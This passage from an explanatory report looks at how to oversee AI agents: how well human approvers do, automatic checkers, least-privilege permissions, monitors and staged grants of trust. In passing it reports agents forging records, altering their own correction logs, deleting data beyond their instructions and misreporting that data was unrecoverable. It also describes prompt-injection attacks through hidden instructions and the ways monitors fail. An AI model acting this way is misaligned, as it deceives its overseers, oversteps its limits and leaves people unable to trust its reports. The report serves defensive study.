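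The evidence is also filtered before the public sees it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates the team could investigate and could remove non-public information from its findings. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it says so. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. AI agents did much of the reading, because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 contained false records that the agents under investigation had created. The false records METR noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out more skilful forgeries.

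According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. These questions were outside the scope of METR's work on Hugging Face and remain open.

A larger sample of incidents might show whether autonomy makes harm worse. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have coded some of them for autonomy and severity. *Designing Accountability into the Agentic Economy* (Tanya Matanda, 2026) analysed 214 coded incidents and found that rights violations were 2.67 times as common in incidents involving the more autonomous systems as in incidents involving systems under human control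 (p = 0.030).

This is weak evidence for several reasons. Matanda calls the figure a rate in one place and an odds ratio in another. If 20% of incidents with human-controlled systems violated someone's rights, a rate 2.67 times as high would be 53%, while an odds ratio of 2.67 would mean 40%. She also ran several comparisons, so one was more likely to reach significance at the usual 5% threshold by chance. She points out that organisations often use highly autonomous systems in areas where rights are already at stake, such as facial recognition and hiring. She reports no comparison of severity between levels of autonomy, so her analysis doesn't show whether incidents with more autonomous systems do more damage.

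## How much do human approval and narrower permissions reduce harm?

A company can make an agent safer without changing its model by requiring human approval, which reduces autonomy, or by narrowing its permissions, which reduces authority. Experiments so far suggest that narrowing permissions is the better first step. Reviewers miss many of the harmful actions they are shown, while limiting an agent to the tools its task needs stopped most attacks in one benchmark without making the agent less useful. But an agent can also do harm with permissions it needs, and in those cases a person or another system has to check the action itself.

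### How often people accept an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. A perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands. But they may also reject a plan because they wanted something built differently.

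Many users have stopped reviewing some or all of their agents' actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In Anthropic's usage data, users skipped review more often as they gained experience.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through under automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only problems, they show how approval fails but not how often.

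### How many harmful actions reviewers catch

To test reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

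This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. But testers who click quickly may see more requests in a session, so the drop could partly reflect differences between testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which may make the overall rate lower than it would be in real work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check.

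Reviewers did much better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which asked 80 volunteers to accept or refuse 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke limits the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens. Every row in the table covers 120 harmful and 120 legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests accepted | Median time |
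|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's limits and a full log of earlier steps as well | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is unclear whether arranging the information better helped, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

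Even with the barest screen, the volunteers did more than three times as well as Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half the requests in this study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A clerk who approves 1,000 payments a month, two of them faulty, is in much the same position as those testers.

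Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The last group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

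| | Requests seen | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching requests accepted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 10 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules saw fewer requests than people who had to decide on every one, but they blocked less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they accepted two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Their higher acceptance rate is partly a selection effect, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, but that doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that a request had already been checked.

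Some of the accepted actions were probably welcome. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Approval lets people judge each request, which a fixed permission doesn't, but it also makes their mistakes hard to count.

Other studies suggest what people rely on when they don't check everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and how busy or tired they are. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often decided whether to look further based on whether the program seemed to work, and a visible failure could prompt them to return to careful review. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A payments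 clerk might similarly rely on the amount matching the invoice, even though a forged invoice would pass that check.

### A clerk who catches one fault in five

The original payments example assumed that the clerk catches 80% of faulty payments. Given Anthropic's result, 20% is a more sensible figure for planning, at least until the company has tested its own clerk. At that rate, an average of 1.6 of the two faulty payments a month would get through, instead of 0.4.

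| Expected loss a month | Limit of $500 a payment | Limit of $200,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk catches 80% of faults | $200 | $80,000 |
| Clerk catches 20% of faults | $800 | $320,000 |
| No approval | $1,000 | $400,000 |

With the $200,000 limit, the expected loss rises from $80,000 to $320,000 a month. The agent still counts as having low autonomy, because it can't pay anyone without the clerk, but its expected loss is four-fifths that of an agent that pays alone.

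The clerk is still worth employing if their time costs $4,000 a month, since even a 20% catch rate saves $80,000 a month at the high limit. The danger is that the company will rely on an overestimated catch rate when it sets the limit. A manager who believes the rate is 80% expects that raising the limit from $500 to $200,000 will add about $80,000 a month to the expected loss, but at a 20% rate it will add about $319,000.

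### Automatic checks in place of a reviewer

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with a check by a second model. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so a hidden instruction in a web page can't reach the second model directly.

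The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its human testers. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Having the testers review the commands that the check let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The checker did somewhat worse on subtler cases. Anthropic collected 52 real agent actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and an earlier version of the checker let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated an instruction to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls switching to the checker "arguably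 a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment's result, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

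Auto mode gives an agent more autonomy because no person decides on each action. But it may well lower the risk, since it seems to catch more faults than a typical reviewer.

### How much unused authority agents have

Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do even when no one is paying attention. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

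Measurements of excess permissions are incomplete. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed that 6,590 (nearly 10%) had more privilege than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites far higher figures for ordinary software. One study found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, and in one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The GitHub and cloud figures don't describe AI agents, but an agent that is given such an account also gets its excess permissions.

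Agents don't reliably choose the narrower tool or permission themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test in 544 scenarios where six of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating phones granted too many permissions in ordinary pop-ups, with no attacker involved.

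*Ajar* (2026) measures leftover privilege, meaning the permissions an agent has but hasn't used. Logs don't show these permissions, so *Ajar* tests the agent's access controls with requests the agent never made and records which ones they allow.

### Limiting an agent to its task

The clearest evidence for restricting tools comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks while reading material that contains hidden instructions. Doron Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, compared several defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks, using published runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

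| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Detector for hidden instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 6.5% | 69.7% |

In the last row, a model picks the tools from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, so hidden text can't influence the choice. This cut successful attacks by 86% with no loss of usefulness. The detector gave similar protection but made the agent fail many more ordinary tasks.

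Tighter limits bring smaller gains in safety and block more ordinary tasks. Doron Shavit, who works for a security company, also tested a stricter system on the logged runs. Restricting tools and some of their inputs, such as the recipient of an email, while letting the agent freely look up the user's own data, let 4.3% of attacks succeed and blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks. Also requiring the steps to follow a set order reduced successful attacks to 2.0% but blocked 23.2% of ordinary tasks. These figures assume that a blocked agent gives up, which makes the system look safer and less useful than it might be in practice.

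How much harm such limits prevent today depends on how easily attackers fool the agent. When Doron Shavit tried the same attack on a newer model, GPT-5.2, it failed in all 20 runs. Yet *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully crafted attacks on four models, including GPT-5, had average success rates of 79% and 91% for two kinds of agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review. A company can't assume that new attacks on its agent would succeed as rarely as those in the safest of these tests.

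Limits set by job role are much looser than limits set by task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, wrote 600 tasks for an imaginary company and labelled each with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. A small language model learned to predict those permissions from the task description. On 100 test tasks, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 28% of total permissions, weighted by risk. Applying both this limit and the predicted limits for each task removed 84%.

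But 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% would be too disruptive for enforcement, and no version of the system met all the requirements. The 84% also includes those wrongly removed permissions, and it measures what an attacker could try rather than what one achieved.

Neither kind of restriction can remove a permission that the task requires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as changing a scheduled bank transfer. The payments agent has this problem constantly, because its job is to send money, which is what a fraudster wants. Removing its other tools wouldn't help, but allowing payments only to bank accounts the company has already verified would. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends limiting each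 tool's inputs and the data it returns, as well as the list of tools.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden outcome

Permissions and approvals usually apply to one action at a time, but harm can come from a sequence of actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Every check passes because the agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal. Only someone who knows what went into the file can see the breach.

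Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the result of the next action with the user's original limits. They tested it on two small models in simulated office work. One model carried out an unauthorised action in 52 of 120 runs under attack without the monitor, and in 6 of 120 when the monitor blocked suspicious actions. With blocking on, the model completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104.

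Most of the benefit came from the monitor's memory of earlier steps. Without it, the monitor detected only 20% of the violations that depended on a sequence of steps, down from 86%. The monitor also needs complete records from every tool. When some were missing, the agent finished only 77% of its ordinary tasks, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't verify. Showing the monitor's findings to human reviewers didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 out of 30 of these whether they saw the findings or a plain log.

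In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Kida Huang (2026) argues that people authorise tasks, systems control individual operations, and harm arises from the combined outcome of those operations. The argument is sound, but some of the essay's examples don't fit it well. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, and Amazon's coding tool deleted a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. In both cases, one destructive action did most of the damage, and a reviewer who understood that action could have stopped it.

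The essay takes two remedies from other work. The first is to hand over a task only if the system can automatically verify its outcome, and the second is to have the user approve a description of the end result before the agent starts. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think people would engage with such a description. But somebody has to write down what counts as success, which is feasible for payments, where each one should match an order and a delivery, and much harder for a request to tidy an inbox.

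The description must also be stored where the agent can't lose it. Kida Huang recounts how a researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her decision. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted messages until she shut it down by hand. Ying and colleagues had deliberately produced the same failure in simulations.

Some limits on outcomes are much simpler to enforce. A bank can cap an agent's daily payments, for example, without understanding why the agent made them.

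### Costs and the choice between them

The burdens listed in the table come from different studies and tasks, so they are a more reliable guide to the kind of burden each measure brings than to the exact size of that burden.

| Measure | Delay | Labour | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 16 to 39 seconds a decision, plus waiting for the person | Grows with the number of actions | Hossain and colleagues: reviewers refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests |
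| A second model checks each action | Short | Little for the user | Anthropic: blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Tools chosen for each task | One model call at the start | Little | Doron Shavit: none found |
| Permissions predicted for each task | Up to about a second at the start | Labelling example tasks and maintaining the list | Noyan: 23% of tasks lost a needed permission |
| Contents tracked across steps | 0.02 seconds a check | Complete records from every tool | Hossain and colleagues: about 3% fewer of all tasks completed |

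At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, approving 1,000 payments a month takes 4.5 hours if the reviewer gets a short description of each, and 9 hours if the reviewer gets the evidence arranged for review. The delay may be a bigger drawback than the reviewer's time, because an agent that needs approval at midnight does nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt it early may be more productive anyway.

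Narrowing an agent's permissions is better than requiring human approval when the agent doesn't need the permission, or when it acts too often or too fast for anyone to review its actions. Removing an unneeded permission doesn't make the agent less useful, and the protection doesn't weaken as the agent takes more actions. Unneeded permissions account for a large share of agents' excess access in practice, such as a payments agent's access to every mailbox in the company.

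Approval is the better choice when the agent needs a dangerous permission but rarely uses it, and the right decision depends on information that only the reviewer has. It also suits actions that affect other people. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic checks for all of his own code but reviews requests himself when the work affects other teams.

An agent needs both human approval and narrower permissions when it must sometimes take actions that are large and hard to undo. Suppose that 980 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices are for less than $10,000. The bank could let the agent pay those without approval and require the clerk's approval for anything larger. If every fault in a small payment costs the full $10,000, the expected loss from small payments is $19,600 a month. If the clerk catches 80% of the faults in the 20 large payments, the missed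 ones add $1,600, for a total of $21,200. That is about a quarter of the $80,000 expected when an equally careful clerk approves all 1,000 payments.

The combination also depends much less on the clerk. If the clerk catches only 20% of the faults, the total rises to $26,000 instead of $320,000. With 20 payments a month to check, the clerk has time to phone the supplier about each one. The figures assume that the agent doesn't request a large payment against a small invoice. If a fraudster gets it to request $200,000 against a $400 invoice, that payment will go to the clerk, so the clerk has to compare each large payment with the original order, and not only with what the agent has prepared.

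## How can trust in an agent be extended in stages?

Under staged trust, a company starts an agent with little autonomy or authority, expands one of them as evidence of reliability builds up, and reduces it again if later evidence suggests the agent is unreliable. The payments agent could handle small sums for some months before it pays every invoice under $10,000 on its own.

The idea has wide support. In May 2026, Singapore organised the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, attended by AI companies, government institutes and academics. The exchange led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the tenth, on human oversight, organisations can relax approval requirements when an agent demonstrates reliability, so that it earns wider autonomy instead of getting it by default. Developers are to base the decision on performance data, but the principle doesn't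 specify how good the performance must be. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also ties wider autonomous action to growing trust. These endorsements show agreement that autonomy should grow with trust, but a company still needs rules for when to take each step.

### The procedure

The company first divides the agent's work into classes of action, because a good record in one class is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in another. For the payments agent, the classes might be reading invoices, paying known suppliers, paying new suppliers and changing a supplier's bank details. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for overseeing coding agents, also grants autonomy separately for each class of task.

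Some classes of action need stricter treatment whatever the agent's record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions, based on reputation or certification, for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that change with the risk in fields such as healthcare. It also proposes separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on to other agents, since an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging who else should do it. Starting another agent should therefore be a separate class.

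Every class of action starts at observation or drafting. In observation, a person does the work as before while the agent records what it would have done. This carries almost no risk and lets the company compare the agent's choices directly with the person's. In drafting, the agent prepares the action and a person decides whether it goes ahead.

The company then records outcomes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs a large cloud provider's network, and lists five metrics for deciding when to promote them to a higher level of autonomy: the share of incidents the agents resolve correctly alone, the time they take, the share of actions that were wrong or unnecessary, how often the system has to reverse an action, and how often people overrule the agents. For payments, the company would also need to record the size of each error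 and the date someone found it. A supplier may take a month to complain about a missing payment, so the company can't yet count last week's payments as free of errors.

The conditions for promotion should be in writing before anyone sees the results. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls for verified performance over a minimum number of review periods, so that one lucky month isn't enough. The number of clean runs needed for promotion depends on how rare the feared fault is.

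A named person then authorises the promotion. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) explains that a test score can't determine this decision, because an agent's allowed autonomy is defined by how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. Two companies with the same agent and the same record can reasonably choose differently if only one can afford to lose $10,000.

Demotion shouldn't require anyone's decision. In Malik's system, too many failures in one category of incident automatically lower the agents' level for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice. Automatic demotion removes the kind of choice OpenAI's staff faced in June 2026, when they investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

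### Promotion and demotion in *The Digital Apprentice*

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) turns these steps into a formula. Its agent learns a professional's way of working by watching. Autonomy has four tiers and is set separately for each skill, so the agent can work alone on one skill while a person still checks every output of another.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
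|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Studies how people do the work and produces nothing | Guides the conclusions it draws |
| Sandbox | Writes drafts that stay isolated | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carries out the skill alone under automatic monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

To leave the observe-only tier, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on its correction rate, r, which is the share of outputs in a fixed window that a person had to correct. With 100 invoices in the window and three corrections, r is 3%. The rule for promotion is:

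**promote if r(now) < r(three windows ago), and r(now) ≤ a set limit, and enough outputs pass a quality score, and a person authorises it**

The quality condition applies only where the company has a validated way to score outputs. The other three always apply.

The first condition is meant to detect improvement, but an agent with no corrections now and none three windows ago hasn't improved, so it can't be promoted until it makes a mistake and recovers. Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 2% and each window holds 100 outputs, the later window will look better than the earlier one about 40% of the time. For both reasons, the set limit is the more useful test.

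A correction rate also gives a misspelt reference the same weight as a payment to the wrong account. A company could fix this by setting a separate limit for each kind of fault, as it must for catch rates.

A more serious problem is that corrections depend on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose the payments agent makes two faulty payments a month and the clerk's catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. Average corrections fall from 1.6 a month to 0.4, so the agent appears four times as reliable even though only the clerk has changed. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and planting occasional errors to see who notices. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was in effect such a check, and 86% of the testers failed it.

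Each promotion requires a recorded human authorisation, so the agent can't promote itself. An instruction isn't enough to enforce this. The agent must have no write access to the limits, the correction log or the record of authorisations, since agents in Ying and colleagues' simulations occasionally altered such records. An agent might also gain autonomy by influencing the reviewer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the open question of how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

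Demotion is easier than promotion. The system lowers the agent's tier without waiting for a person if the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or if the inputs differ too much from those the agent has seen before. To return, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense because, at the $200,000 limit, an unnecessary month of approval wastes only the clerk's time, while a month wrongly spent without approval can cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

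The correction rate is least informative at the top tier, where it matters most, because people there step in only for exceptions and so correct few outputs even if errors are rising. The check for unfamiliar inputs would help with a redesigned invoice but probably not with a forged one made to look ordinary. The demotion rule is therefore not much use unless a person keeps checking a random sample of the agent's finished work.

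Corrections can rise even when the agent has not become worse. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent from a change in how the professional works and a change in the standard for judging outputs. If the company starts requiring a project code on every payment, the clerk will correct more of the agent's drafts until the agent is given the new rule.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which one model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.717 when the first model could only look things up in the professional's material, and 0.957 after the system had turned that material into structured guidance. When the prompts moved to new topics, the average dropped to 0.930, and the score for giving a clear next step was only 0.770. Switching to another way of generating answers raised the average to 0.957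 and the next-step score to 0.905. The pilot suggests that such a system can detect and repair some declines in quality, at least as judged by another model. It didn't test the promotion or demotion rules, so it is still unknown whether they would keep an unreliable agent out of the autonomous tier.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

An agent's record of good work describes past conditions, which may have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reassessing an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes, using only evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions. Even a genuine test report would not count if it did not apply to the agent's current situation. The reassessed authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for.

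His example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. When prices become much more volatile, the test results no longer apply, even though the agent, its tools and its passwords are the same. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or allow only recommendations. If conditions return to the tested range, the agent can regain its authority.

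The Digital Apprentice would usually wait for corrections to accumulate, whereas Shajari's system can act before the first bad trade. For the payments agent, the trigger might be the company buying a foreign subsidiary. Because the agent has never handled the subsidiary's invoices, the company would require approval for them from the first day and leave the agent's authority over the old suppliers' invoices unchanged.

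Shajari also deals with actions that are already under way. Each version of the agent's authority has a number. Suppose the system authorises an order under version 41, then lowers the trading limit while the order waits in a queue. The lower limit creates version 42, and the system rejects the order because the versions don't match. Without this check, a demoted payments agent could still send out the batch it had prepared the evening before.

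Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing and restoring the agent's authority, ignoring irrelevant changes, and blocking outdated orders. They show that the mechanism can work in one domain, but not that it prevents harm. The mechanism also depends on someone listing in advance which evidence relies on which conditions. Unlisted conditions are the most likely source of unpleasant surprises, and Shajari leaves detecting unknown changes as a research problem.

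### Certificates from a third party

In both of these schemes, the organisation that benefits from a promotion also decides on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue autonomy certificates instead. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the model, tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for a minor update.

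Nobody has tested the proposal. A certificate would also cover less than a company needs to know. It would show that the payments agent always stops for approval, but not that the clerk reads what he approves or that $200,000 is a sensible limit. The paper notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that does it without approval. Certificates could come from government agencies, non-profit organisations such as METR, or companies, though a company paid by developers would have some reason to be lenient.

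### Whether to widen autonomy or authority first

Suppose the payments agent has done well in the safest of its four original settings, where it needs approval and has a $500 limit. On the earlier figures, removing approval first adds far less to the expected loss than raising the limit to $200,000 first. The expected loss is the same once both changes are made, but removing approval first lets the company see how the agent performs alone while its mistakes still cost little.

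Removing approval first also produces better evidence about the agent. While the clerk approves every payment, the company is measuring the agent and the clerk together. It can measure the agent alone by checking a sample of payments the agent made without approval.

This evidence doesn't carry over well to larger sums. Large invoices may have unusual terms or formats, and a fraudster has little reason to study an agent that can send only $500. When the company raises the limit, it should require approval again for every payment above the old limit. The agent starts with autonomy over the smallest payments. For each larger band, it gets authority first, with approval required, and autonomy later.

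Raising autonomy and authority at the same time makes failures hard to explain. Suppose the company stops requiring the clerk's approval and raises the agent's $500 payment limit in the same week, and six bad payments go out the next month. The clerk may have been catching more errors than anyone realised, the agent may be worse at large invoices, or the higher limit may have attracted fraud. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the company had only removed approval, every payment would still be under $500, and the clerk's absence would be the most likely cause. For the same reason, installing a new model and adding a group of suppliers should each be a separate step.

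A company with enough invoices can learn more by dropping the approval requirement for a random half of its small suppliers and comparing the two halves. A problem that affects both halves, such as a faulty update, then won't be mistaken for an effect of dropping the requirement.

### A ladder for the payments agent

Each step of the following ladder changes either authority or autonomy. In this example, 600 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices are for up to $500, 380 are for between $500 and $10,000, and 20 are larger. As before, 0.2% of payments are faulty, the clerk catches 80% of the faults she reviews, and each uncaught fault costs the full limit. The clerk pays any invoice that the agent may not pay.

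| Step | What the agent may do | Condition for entry | What causes demotion | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read invoices and orders, and record what it would pay | A manager takes responsibility, and tests show that the permissions hold | Any attempt to go beyond its permissions suspends the agent | $0 |
| 2. Draft small payments | Prepare payments up to $500 for the clerk to approve | Its choices match the clerk's, apart from differences the clerk can explain | Too many corrections: back to step 1 | $120 |
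| 3. Make small payments | Pay up to $500 alone, with a daily cap | Fewer than 1% of its drafts are faulty, and the clerk catches most planted errors | One payment to an unverified account, or too many errors in a weekly sample: back to step 2 | $600 |
| 4. Draft medium payments | Also prepare payments up to $10,000 for approval | The samples from step 3 stay within the error limit for the whole review period | Too many corrections to medium payments: back to step 3 | $2,120 |
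| 5. Make medium payments | Pay up to $10,000 alone, with a higher daily cap | Fewer than about one payment in 5,750 is faulty | One payment to an unverified account, or any serious error in the sample: back to step 4 | $19,600 |

The entry conditions for steps 3 and 5 come from comparing the extra loss with the cost of the clerk's time. If approving 1,000 payments costs $4,000, approving the 600 small ones costs $2,400. Removing that approval adds $480 to the expected loss at the assumed fault rate, so step 3 is well worth taking. Step 3 would break even at a fault rate of 1%.

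Step 5, by contrast, saves about $1,500 of the clerk's time but adds $17,480 to the expected loss. The promotion would pay for itself only if the fault rate fell from one in 500 to about one in 5,750, and the company would need a great many payments to tell those rates apart. With the assumed figures, the agent should stay at step 4 even if everyone is pleased with its record.

The company could make step 5 easier to reach by reducing how much money an error can cost. If separate software refuses any payment larger than the purchase order, an error on a $400 invoice can't turn into a $10,000 payment. This check would probably help more than several additional months of error-free payments.

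Demotion at steps 3 and 5 can follow either a single serious error or a high rate of minor ones. Similarly, in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an agent is demoted after either one verified incident or a sustained fall in its reputation. A rate suits minor errors because even a good agent makes them occasionally. A payment to an unverified account is serious enough to act on at once, and the company can restore the permission later if the cause turns out to be harmless.

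### Evidence from network operations and medicine

Malik gives a rare account of staged trust in production, describing a system of agents that repair networks. The agents first only give advice, then act with prior approval, then act with later review, and finally act alone in approved categories. They now resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and Malik reports that none of these affected customers.

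These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the stages were responsible. The system also limits how many devices one action can affect, allows only reversible actions and undoes repairs that fail a check. Those measures could have prevented harm even if the agents had started at the highest level. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports no promotion thresholds, number of demotions or comparison with a system that lacked stages. His fifth level also gives an agent new authority as well as more autonomy, since it lets the agent revise its own operating procedures. Those revisions change the agent whose record justified the promotion.

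Medicine has much longer experience with extending trust in stages. Since 2005, medical educators have used "entrustable professional activities", units of clinical work that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. A trainee might be ready to take a patient's history alone but still need supervision for a procedure. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* distinguishes a supervisor's on-the-spot decisions from formal ones, which resemble a licence for one activity. A team typically makes the formal decisions, using many observations. Team decisions are a good model for an agent's promotions, because a single clerk who has grown used to the agent may be the wrong person to judge it.

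Some evidence suggests that supervisors place more trust in people they consider more skilled. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,217 evaluations of 353 medical students. Within individual clinical placements, how far supervisors trusted a student with an activity correlated with how they rated the related skill, with coefficients from 0.43 to 0.75. Differences in rated skill therefore account statistically for 18% to 56% of the variation in trust.

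But the same supervisors gave both ratings on the same form. A supervisor with a good general impression of a student may score everything high, which would produce a correlation even if the impression were wrong. The study also compares ratings with other ratings, so it can't show whether patients were safer.

In medical practice, supervisors usually entrust tasks without comprehensive structured observation, and their decisions count as subjective ratings, according to *It does not have to be either or!*. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* describes wide variation in how much autonomy trainee doctors get. An agent's record can be far more complete than a trainee's because software can log every action, but this is an advantage only if somebody checks whether the logged actions were correct.

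Supervisors also look for qualities besides skill, such as conscientiousness and truthfulness. For an agent, this means reporting its own errors and stopping when it is unsure. Replit's agent would have fallen short of this standard when it told its user that he couldn't recover the database. A company can test an agent by giving it an invoice that it has no proper way to match and seeing whether it asks or guesses.

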